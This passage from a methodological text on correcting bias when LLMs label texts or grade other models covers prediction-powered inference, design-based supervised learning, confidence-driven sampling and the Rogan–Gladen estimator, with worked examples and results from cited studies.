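Suppose three LLMs label the posts by groups A and B and find gaps of 6, 8 and 10 points. The average is 8 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the gap seems real. If the groups are actually equally hostile, all 8 points are bias that the LLMs share, and the variation between them would not reveal it. Messing notes that the method measures reliability, and that checking whether judges are correct requires outside labels. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, likewise warns that reliability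 analysis does not detect systematic bias.

Messing's method also has no term for differential error, where a judge's error depends on which model it is grading. This kind of error can change a ranking of models. A researcher can look for part of it without reference labels by calculating the difference between two models separately for each judge. If that difference varies across judges, at least some of them have errors that differ between the two models.

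### How Google's advice compares

In October 2026 Google published advice on auditing LLM judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends running the judge several times to check that its scores are stable, comparing it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and using more than one judge.

The stability check finds random variation but not bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found repeatability above 0.95 alongside severe bias towards answers in a particular position. Google suggests that consensus between several judge models can help teams notice, without immediate human review, when a judge gets worse. That should work if only one judge changes, but it can't detect a mistake that they all make.

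The comparison with human experts is closest to the procedure described here. Google warns that a lenient judge can seem accurate when most test items are valid, which is also the reason to measure sensitivity and specificity separately. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. But Lagonsin does not mention calculating separate error rates for each group or graded model.

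Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends testing a judge on 30 to 50 items that people have rated. A sample that size can reveal a confusing instruction or a judge that passes almost everything, but it is far too small to compare error rates between groups. *Build an expert judge*, from the same site, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between human experts.

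The hostility annotator with unequal specificities would pass the same threshold, even though its labels produce the false gap of 8 points. Its kappa with the reference labels is 0.72 overall, 0.82 for group A and 0.63 for group B.

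## Correcting an estimate with human labels

A researcher can correct for differential error with the same validation sample that exposed it. The researcher computes the estimate from the LLM's labels on all the texts, measures the LLM's average error on the texts that people have also labelled, and subtracts that error from the estimate. If the sample is random, this works even when the LLM is badly biased. But the corrected estimate has a wider confidence interval than the uncorrected one, and sometimes it is hardly more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

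### Subtracting the average error

In the two-group example, 20% of posts are hostile in both groups, but the LLM marks 22% of group A's posts and 30% of group B's. Suppose the LLM labels 1,000 posts from each group, and both the LLM and people label a separate random sample of 200 from each. On average, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's rate on the 1,000 posts | 22% | 30% |
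| Validation posts the LLM marks as hostile | 44 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Validation posts people mark as hostile | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| LLM's average error | +2 points | +10 points |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 20% |

The false gap of 8 points disappears, and the researcher doesn't need to know what caused it.

This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), a framework that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, set it out, the estimate for each group is

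(average LLM label on *N* posts) + (average of human label minus LLM label on *n* validation posts)

and its variance, the square of the standard error, is

Var(LLM label)/*N* + Var(human label − LLM label)/*n*

The first term shrinks as the LLM labels more posts. The second term depends on how much the LLM's error varies from post to post, and for a given LLM, only more human labels reduce it. In group A, 4% of posts are false alarms and 2% are misses, so the standard error is 2.2 points. In group B, 12% are false alarms, and the standard error is 2.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 3.6 points.

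With the human labels alone, the standard error would be 4.0 points. The LLM's 2,000 extra labels therefore help about as much as 40 more human labels per group would. Without the correction, the standard error is 2.0 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points and excludes the true value of zero. The corrected interval runs from about −7 to 7.

In group B, the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than the estimate from human labels alone, which has a standard error of 2.8 points. The LLM makes so many mistakes there that correcting for them adds more noise than its labels remove.

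### Giving the LLM less weight

The researcher can avoid that loss by relying on the LLM only partly. The tuned estimate is

human average on the sample + λ × (LLM average on the *N* posts − LLM average on the sample)

This is the PPI formula above when λ is 1, and it uses only the human labels when λ is 0. The term in brackets shows whether the validation sample differs from the other posts. If the LLM marks 33% of group B's validation posts but only 30% of its other posts, the sample probably contains too many hostile posts by chance, so the researcher lowers the human-labelled rate a little. Both LLM averages contain the same bias, which cancels, so no fixed value of λ biases the estimate.

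The best λ is the covariance between the human and LLM labels, divided by (1 + *n*/*N*) times the variance of the LLM labels. That gives 0.66 for group A and 0.48 for group B. The standard error of the difference falls from 3.6 to 2.9 points, which is about as precise as using 370 human labels per group alone, instead of 200. The first calculation gained little precision partly because it gave the LLM labels too much weight.

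Labelling more posts with the LLM would add little precision. Even unlimited LLM labels would lower the standard error only to 2.7 points, whereas doubling the human labels to 400 per group would lower it to 2.2.

### Why the LLM can be wrong in any way

Researchers often want more than a difference between two averages. They may also want to adjust for the year or the length of the post, for example. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for this purpose. It gives every post a corrected label, which the researcher then uses as the outcome in an ordinary regression:

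corrected label = *g* + (*R*/π) × (human label − *g*)

Here *g* is a prediction of the human label, π is the probability of selecting the post for human labelling, and *R* is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, *g* is the LLM's label.

Suppose the LLM has marked a harmless post as hostile, so *g* is 1, and people label one post in five. If they don't label this post, its corrected label is 1, which is wrong. If they do, it is 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4. A label of −4 means nothing for a single post, but the corrected label has a four-in-five chance of being 1 and a one-in-five chance of being −4, so it averages 0, which is correct.

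The same holds for any post and any prediction, because

(1 − π) × *g* + π × [*g* + (human label − *g*)/π] = human label

The prediction cancels out, so the correction works whether the LLM is wrong about one dialect, one party or everything. The proof relies on how the researcher chose the sample, not on how the LLM behaves. For a regression, Egami and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the right values as the data grow and that the confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

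Better predictions still make the estimate more precise. DSL therefore uses a small machine-learning model to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other information about the post. In the example, the model would learn that a post the LLM marked as hostile is actually hostile about 82% of the time in group A but only 60% in group B. Using these probabilities instead of the LLM's label of 1 has much the same effect as tuning λ. The researcher splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model predicts labels it has already seen.

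For linear regression, Ludwig and colleagues describe a simpler procedure. The researcher regresses the LLM's labels on the variables of interest, regresses the LLM's errors in the validation sample on the same variables, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. In the two-group example, the corrected estimate is 8 minus 8, or zero. Ludwig and colleagues also cover the case where the LLM's label is a predictor, which needs a different correction.

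All of these methods fail if the researcher doesn't know the sampling probabilities or if some posts have no chance of selection, as when people label only the posts that the LLM marked. If labellers skip the posts they find hardest, the actual probabilities differ from the planned ones. The guarantee also covers only the collection of texts that the sample came from, so this year's sample can't correct next year's posts. Errors in the human labels carry over into the result, because the correction treats those labels as the truth.

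Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was, using 100 human labels and labels from Flan-UL2, an older Google model. On misinformation, the model was 78% accurate, but the share estimated from its labels was off by 9 points, and fewer than 1% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. With DSL, 96% of the intervals did, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate, adding its labels through DSL did no harm but barely helped, with a typical error of 4.9 points compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

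The last test ran a logistic regression on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using topic labels from GPT-3. The typical error with DSL was 14% lower than with the human labels alone, and 31% lower when GPT-3's prompt included five examples. Some researchers instead train a classifier on the human labels and analyse its predictions without the correction term. This method was often about as accurate as DSL in these tests, but its confidence intervals are not reliable.

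### Sending doubtful items to people

Since the sampling probabilities only have to be known, and not equal, the researcher can spend more of the human labels where the LLM is likely to be wrong. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their version of this confidence-driven inference. It works as follows:

1. The LLM labels every text and then, in a second prompt, gives the probability that its label is right.
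2. As people label texts, a small model learns how large the LLM's errors tend to be at each level of stated confidence.
3. Each text's chance of going to a person is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. The researcher updates the model after every 50 or 100 texts.
4. The final estimate weights each human correction by one over the text's chance of selection, as DSL does, and includes a tuned λ so that it can fall back on the human labels if the LLM's are useless.

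Suppose the LLM mislabels 4% of 800 high-confidence posts and 36% of 200 low-confidence posts. The square roots of these error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so a low-confidence post should be three times as likely to go to a person. With 200 human labels, people would read about 14% of the high-confidence posts and 43% of the low-confidence ones. This reduces the variance from sampling the corrections by about 30%, compared with choosing the 200 posts uniformly at random.

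In one test, Gligorić and colleagues estimated how hedging affects whether people find an online request polite. Confidence-driven inference made each human label worth about 30% more than it would be without the LLM's labels. A version with random sampling and full trust in the LLM made each label worth 17% less, the same kind of loss as in group B. Using only the LLM's labels gave 90% confidence intervals that contained the target value 52% of the time. The paper reports that confidence-driven inference needed over 25% fewer human labels in each of its three settings: politeness, stance on global warming and political bias in news.

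The saving depends on whether the LLM assigns low confidence to the labels it gets wrong, and the toxicity tests by Casanova and colleagues suggest that it may not. If the LLM marks harmless posts in group B's dialect as hostile with high confidence, people will label few of them. The estimate stays valid on average, but the large weights on those few posts can make it unstable. It is safer to give every post a reasonable minimum chance of selection and to set a separate quota for each group.

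### A limit on what a judge can save

AI developers most need to grade their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the model is better than the judge, the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers it grades and whatever correction the researcher uses.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label does the work of at most

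1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels. The theorem says that if the judge agrees with the reference labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the graded model is right, ρ² can't exceed one half. Each human label is then worth at most two.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so its verdicts are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. If half of its mistakes are wrong answers it passes and half are correct answers it rejects, ρ² is about 0.20, and each human label is as informative as 1.25 labels used without the judge. If all its mistakes are correct answers it rejects, each label is as informative as 1.8. A judge that passes every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

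This limit matters for safety tests, where most answers are harmless. If a model gives safe answers to 98% of requests, even a judge that is right 97% of the time can't save more than half of the human labels. The limit does not apply to the hostility annotator in group A, because it labels 94% of the group's posts correctly and only 80% of those posts are harmless. With unlimited LLM labels, each human label would count for as much as about 3.1 human labels alone in group A and 1.75 in group B.

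The proof assumes right-or-wrong verdicts, items chosen at random, and an unbiased correction that uses only the scores, not the questions' content. For PPI, a similar limit holds when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict. The limit rises as the judge improves. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model, each human label could be worth up to four without the judge. Such a judge is possible on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Sampling separately from different kinds of question can also exceed the limit in principle, but it rarely did in the paper's tests of new models.

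Actual savings in human labels were often well below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, each human label was worth less than two labels used without a judge, unless a leading model of the time was judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always worth less than two. The value slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B and gave probabilities instead of verdicts. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

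### How often uncorrected labels change a conclusion

Correction saves at most some of the human work, so a researcher may skip it and rely on a good LLM. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured the risk of doing so. The study used 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, on subjects including the ideology of party manifestos, hate speech and misinformation about Covid-19. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

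The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label's frequency differed between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". They ran every comparison once with the human labels and once with each set of LLM labels, and counted a conclusion from LLM labels as wrong if it differed from the human-label conclusion in significance or direction.

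| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The false positives are a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns are shares of those for which they did. The overall risk gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight. (A summary table in the paper puts the risk at 27% for the largest models and 47% for the smallest, but the detailed results support the figures of about 31% and 50%.)

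The false positives are the best evidence of differential error. For hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, random labels rarely produced one, but GPT-4o's labels did a quarter of the time. Baumann and colleagues also added random mistakes to the human labels until their F1 score matched that of an LLM's labels. For several models and tasks, the LLM's labels led to more wrong conclusions than the randomly altered labels did.

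Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by about 40% on average. A high F1 score did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half of the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as political ideology.

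A researcher could usually get the result they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, and at least one hid the difference for 98% of the hypotheses that had one. With only the seven strongest models, the figures were still 70% and 68%.

The 31% figure can count a trivial difference as a wrong conclusion. For example, a result with a p-value of 0.04 using human labels and 0.06 using the LLM's counts as wrong, although the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial far from it. But the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so real tasks may be harder. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better, though the gains from larger models were getting smaller within this study.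 Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the Llama models' risk by only 5 points.

### Why trying more prompts is not enough

Ludwig and colleagues found the same sensitivity in economics. They had five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts with each model. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's share returns. The estimates differed in size and even in direction depending on the model and prompt.

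Reporting all these results is more honest than picking one, but it does not show which is right. Even if 60% of the combinations suggest a positive relation, they may share an error, which a statistical model that treats errors as independent would not correct. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to estimate a relation must collect a validation sample.

With the correction, every model and prompt estimates the same quantity, which is the result that human labels would give for all the texts. This leaves researchers much less room to choose a prompt that gives the answer they want. Corrected estimates still vary by chance, however, so researchers still have to settle on the model and prompt first. Ludwig and colleagues suggest choosing the combination whose errors bias the regression least, which is more relevant than the highest F1 score. It is safest to make this choice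 using different human labels from those used for the correction.

### What correction costs in practice

Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 remedies, using 25 to 1,000 human labels. The remedies differed in how they selected texts for people to label, which LLM they used, and whether they analysed the human labels alone, mixed them with the LLM's labels, or applied DSL or confidence-driven inference.

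Replacing some of the LLM's labels with human ones left a false positive rate of 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered it considerably. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often than analyses that mixed the labels without correction, by up to 60 percentage points. Using only the human labels gave a false positive rate of about 10% with 100 labels. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20%, the lowest of any remedy on average.

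The extra misses occur because there are too few human labels to detect small differences reliably, not because the corrections are defective. In the hostility example, suppose the true rates are 20% in group A and 25% in group B. The uncorrected LLM labels give rates of 22% and 34%, and the difference is almost always significant. But it is also almost always significant when the groups are equally hostile, so a significant result is not evidence of a real difference. With 200 human labels per group, the tuned correction would detect the real difference about 38% of the time, compared with about 22% for the human labels alone.

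The human labels alone did better than the corrected estimates, which is more surprising because a well-tuned correction should do at least as well in large samples. Ludwig and colleagues found the opposite when they repeatedly drew 5,000 congressional bills, revealed the human topic labels for 250 of them, and estimated how topics were related to the bills' sponsors. The corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their confidence intervals had about the right coverage. Their mean squared error was lower than that of the human labels alone for every combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt. Bias and coverage were similar with only 125 human labels.

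The two studies probably disagree partly because they had different amounts of unlabelled text. Ludwig and colleagues had 20 bills for every human label. Many of the datasets in the other study contain a few thousand texts or fewer, and the human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, which leaves little for an LLM to add. The studies also measured success differently, one by the size of the error and the other by whether a result was significant. Neither study tested these explanations.

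A direct comparison of the two main methods suggests that the dataset matters too. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on four datasets, covering product reviews, misinformation, biographies and offensive German tweets. DeepSeek v3, Phi-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and BERT, an older and much smaller language model, labelled the texts. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with four predictors and measured how far each method's coefficients were from those obtained with expert labels for every text.

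On average, PPI was always more accurate than the expert labels alone, and DSL was usually more accurate than PPI. But on the misinformation data, DSL was less accurate than the expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find the cause, though they ruled out optimisation problems. Agreement between the LLM and the experts did not predict where DSL would fail. They suspect that DSL's weights may make it unstable.

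Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the benchmark started at 200. Egami and colleagues got good results with 100, but they were estimating a single percentage, while the benchmark involved estimating five coefficients at once. A sample large enough to correct one average may be too small for a regression with several predictors.

### When to use the human labels alone

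The validation sample itself shows how much the LLM's labels can help. With the best λ, each human label is worth about

1 / (1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*))

human labels, where ρ is now the correlation between the human and LLM labels within a group. In the example, this is 2.3 for group A and 1.6 for group B. If it is close to 1 in both groups, the researcher might as well report the human-labelled result, which is easier to explain and has fewer ways to go wrong.

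Using human labels alone also makes sense when the dataset is small. If people can label 1,000 of 1,500 texts, the LLM would add little, and labelling the rest by hand may take less effort than validating a model. Human labels alone are also reasonable for a regression with several predictors and fewer than about 200 human labels, because the corrections may be unstable. The human-only estimate will be imprecise too, but its confidence interval will usually show this.

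The correction is worthwhile when the dataset is large and the LLM is reasonably accurate, because it reduces the number of human labels needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25%, a researcher would need about 1,090 human labels per group without the LLM, but about 475 with LLM labels on a very large number of posts. The reduction can be greater for rare categories, because researchers can use the LLM to find likely cases for people to label.

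The researcher can report both the corrected estimate and the human-only one, since they measure the same quantity and the human-only one needs no extra labels. If they differ by more than chance would explain, there is probably an error in the sampling weights or the code. The researcher should choose the main estimate beforehand to avoid the temptation to pick whichever is significant.

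## Correcting a comparison between graded models

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs human labels for every model in a comparison, because it corrects each score by the judge's average error on that model's own answers. At 200 labels per model, a team comparing ten models needs 2,000, and each new release adds 200. The team could avoid most of this labeling with a formula from disease screening, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured once, to correct every model's score. But if the judge's error rates differ between models, this correction can make a false difference between their scores larger.

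### From disease screening to grading

Written in terms of J, the earlier formula for an observed rate becomes

observed rate = J × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

The numerator is the judge's reported rate minus the rate it would report if no answer were correct, and dividing by J reverses the shrinkage. Rogan and Gladen published this adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease.

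*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, so the corrected rate is 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that error comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

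The formula can also give a negative corrected rate, which is impossible, if the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labelled items and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A negative rate is a warning that the estimated error rates don't fit the data, and rounding it up to zero would hide the problem.

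### The case for measuring error rates once

The Rogan–Gladen estimator can handle a change in model accuracy, but a PPI correction carried over from one model to another can't. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 gives a model that is right 60% of the time a score of 62%, which is 2 points too high, and a model that is right 80% of the time a score of 76%, which is 4 points too low. Subtracting the first model's error from the second model's score gives 74%, which is further from the truth. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for the second model is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 80%.

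Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator for this reason. In a simulation, they kept the accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varied the accuracy of the human-labelled answers from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen was the only one of the five estimators they compared that stayed unbiased throughout.

The simulation assumes the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets of answers. Lee and colleagues defend this by pointing out that teams normally use one judge and one prompt for both. That argument is good when the same model produced both sets, but much weaker when the model changes, because a judge may pass more of one model's mistakes than another's, or react to a model's style.

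The paper's test on real data used GPT-4.1-mini to judge comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and corrected the win rates of six models. The bias fell close to zero, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the labelled and test comparisons were random splits of the same data, so the test could not show whether error rates measured on one model apply to another.

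### How reuse enlarges a false gap

Models A and B each answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.80 on A and 0.60 on B, perhaps because B's wrong answers are more persuasive.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Raw score | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 71% | 11 points |
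| Both corrected with B's error rates | 44% | 60% | 16 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

When both models share the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the comparison:

corrected difference = raw difference / J

A shared correction therefore can't change which model is ahead, as long as J is above zero. It only enlarges the gap, which helps if shrinkage was the sole problem. The standard error grows by about the same factor, so a false gap that was statistically significant before the correction usually stays significant.

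PPI does not avoid this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, shows that when PPI uses one model's labels to correct another model's score, only a weight of 1/J removes the bias. With that weight, PPI becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Fiedler also derives the size of the error. When a team corrects a new model's score with error rates from an old model, the bias is

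[true rate × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − true rate) × (difference in specificity)] / J

where each difference is the new model's value minus the old one's, and J comes from the old model. For model B, this is −0.4 × (−0.20) / 0.70, or 11 points. The weights on the two differences add up to 1. If neither sensitivity nor specificity differs by more than 5 points, the bias can't be more than 5 points divided by J, which is about 7 points when J is 0.70.

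### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler tested the corrections on questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, decided whether each model's reasoning led to the correct option without seeing its final answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the reference labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to measure the judges' errors. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers, as a team might if it had labelled its current model's answers and wanted to test a new model.

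On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimated differences in Gemma 3's favour were:

| Method | Difference (truth: +4.8 points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
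| Tuned PPI, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction treated the extra rejections as wrong answers and put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong conclusion, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI identified the better model with no more labels in total than the shared correction, but its interval narrowly missed the true difference.

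That miss probably came from an unlucky split of the questions, with Gemma 3 doing better, relative to Qwen, on the third that had labels than on the rest. Mistral Large's J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09, so tuned PPI gave that judge's verdicts very little weight and relied almost entirely on the reference labels. With the other judge, PPI gave nearly the same estimate, +13.7 points. Fiedler draws a more worrying conclusion from the miss, that no estimator is safe when the judge is this poor.

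In simulations with a true difference of 5 points, the shared correction became more biased as the gap between the judge's J for the two models grew. When J was 0.3 for one model, a gap of 0.3 was enough to make the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. Tuned PPI with separate labels stayed reliable throughout.

The difference between two raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large gave both models scores of about 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the raw difference was +2.5 points, almost exactly the true +2.6. A researcher who looked only at that difference could not have known how inaccurate the judge was. The shared correction changed the difference to +12.6 points.

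### What J can and can't reveal

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is whether J is large enough, since dividing by a small J magnifies every error. With a J of 0.3, an uncertainty of 2 points in the raw difference becomes almost 7. The second is whether J differs between the models. The comparison on the biology questions clearly failed both checks, because J was close to zero for Gemma 3 and the interval for the difference in J was far from zero.

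The shared correction looked much safer on the mathematics questions. Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference between these values included zero. The true difference between the two models' scores was only +0.3 points, but the shared correction gave −5.7 points, with an interval from −10.6 to −1.0, so a team would have concluded that Gemma 3 was worse.

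A small difference in sensitivity explains most of this error. The judge accepted 87.8% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 91.9% of Qwen's. By Fiedler's formula, that difference lowers Gemma 3's corrected score by about 4.5 points, which is enough to decide a near-tie. Reliably detecting a 4-point difference in sensitivity would have taken about 850 correct answers from each model, but the sample contained just over 300.

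Comparing J can also mislead, however many labels are used, because J can be the same for two models even if sensitivity and specificity both differ. This happens in the safety-grading example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where a shared correction would raise the false gap from 14 points to 23.

This also happened in Fiedler's data. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower when grading Gemma 3 than when grading Qwen, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. Its sensitivity was about 5 points higher, which partly offset the gap, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction estimated a difference of +20.8 points between the models when the true difference was +1.2. A difference in J is therefore a reason to doubt a shared correction, but equal values of J don't show that the correction is safe.

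### Testing a correction on each new model

A team could measure the judge's errors on one model, use them to correct its scores, and then check with a small labelled sample whether the same correction works for the next model. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) learn how judge scores correspond to true quality on a base model, use this to predict the quality of a new model's answers, and test whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, the team has to recalibrate or report no score.

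One test of the procedure used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The calibration passed for three variants of the base system, including a near-copy and one with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, whose true scores were 0.31 lower than predicted. The scores treated as true came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a stronger model's scores, but it did not test whether the procedure can recover people's.

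In the example with models A and B, 87% of A's answers that the judge passes are correct, as are 16% of those it fails. Applying these shares to B gives an estimated accuracy of 66%, when its true accuracy is 60%. The team would need about 420 labelled answers from B to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size. With that many labels, it could correct B's score directly, without using A's labels.

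The basic difficulty with reusing a judge's error rates is that justifying it requires labels on the new model's answers, and close comparisons need a lot of them. Reuse saves the most work when a team tests the same models repeatedly, for example on a new batch of questions every month. The models' accuracy may change while the judge's error rates stay about the same, as Lee and colleagues describe. Even then, a change of topic can change the error rates.

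### Which correction is more precise

A team that has labels from every model can use either correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with the same random sample of labels, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. For yes/no labels, tuned PPI reaches the lowest variance possible without further information about the answers.

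For models A and B, with 200 human labels per model and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| PPI | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Tuned PPI | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Rogan–Gladen does no better than the human labels alone on A, and much worse on B. More generally, Lee and colleagues found that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for the estimator to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts. At 0.90, it does so only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, which excludes most safety tests. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

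They also show how to reduce the estimator's variance by choosing which answers to label. After a pilot with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, the team labels more of whichever type is more common in the test set or harder for the judge to grade. This requires a supply of answers that the team already knows to be right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, and each analysis had 41 to 49 human labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so neither correction helped with judges this weak.

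### Assuming a range for the judge's errors

A team may know roughly how good a judge is without knowing its exact error rates on a new model. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use this partial knowledge in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. The team first sets ranges for the judge's error rates, for example from earlier tests or a related task. The method then finds the model failure rate, and the judge sensitivity and false-alarm rate within those ranges, that together best explain both the human labels and the judge's verdicts.

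In simulations where the ranges contained the true values, the method was more accurate than tuned PPI, especially with few human labels or a poor judge. The gain was smaller on two real datasets, where the researchers estimated the ranges from the human-labelled data and mean squared error was up to about 9% lower.

Wrong ranges introduce a bias that more data does not remove. In a simulation with 50 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, narrow ranges in the wrong place could make the method less accurate than PPI, while ranges three times as wide were much safer. When failures are rare, the false-alarm range matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, a small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which uses bounds in a statistical test, also warns that if the judge is worse than the bounds allow,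 the test's false-positive rate can exceed its significance level.

In a comparison, the error-rate ranges have to fit each model. Ranges from an old model can be wrong for a new one, just as exact error rates can, though wide ranges are less likely to be wrong.

A team with no human labels for the new model can also use ranges of error rates as a sensitivity analysis. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying the Rogan–Gladen formula with every plausible pair of error rates. If the team knows only that the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is between 0.60 and 0.80 on each model, the raw scores of 62% and 70% are compatible with B being anywhere from 0 to 27 points better. This range is wide but includes the true difference, whereas the single estimate of 11 points is wrong.

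### When the judge flags nothing

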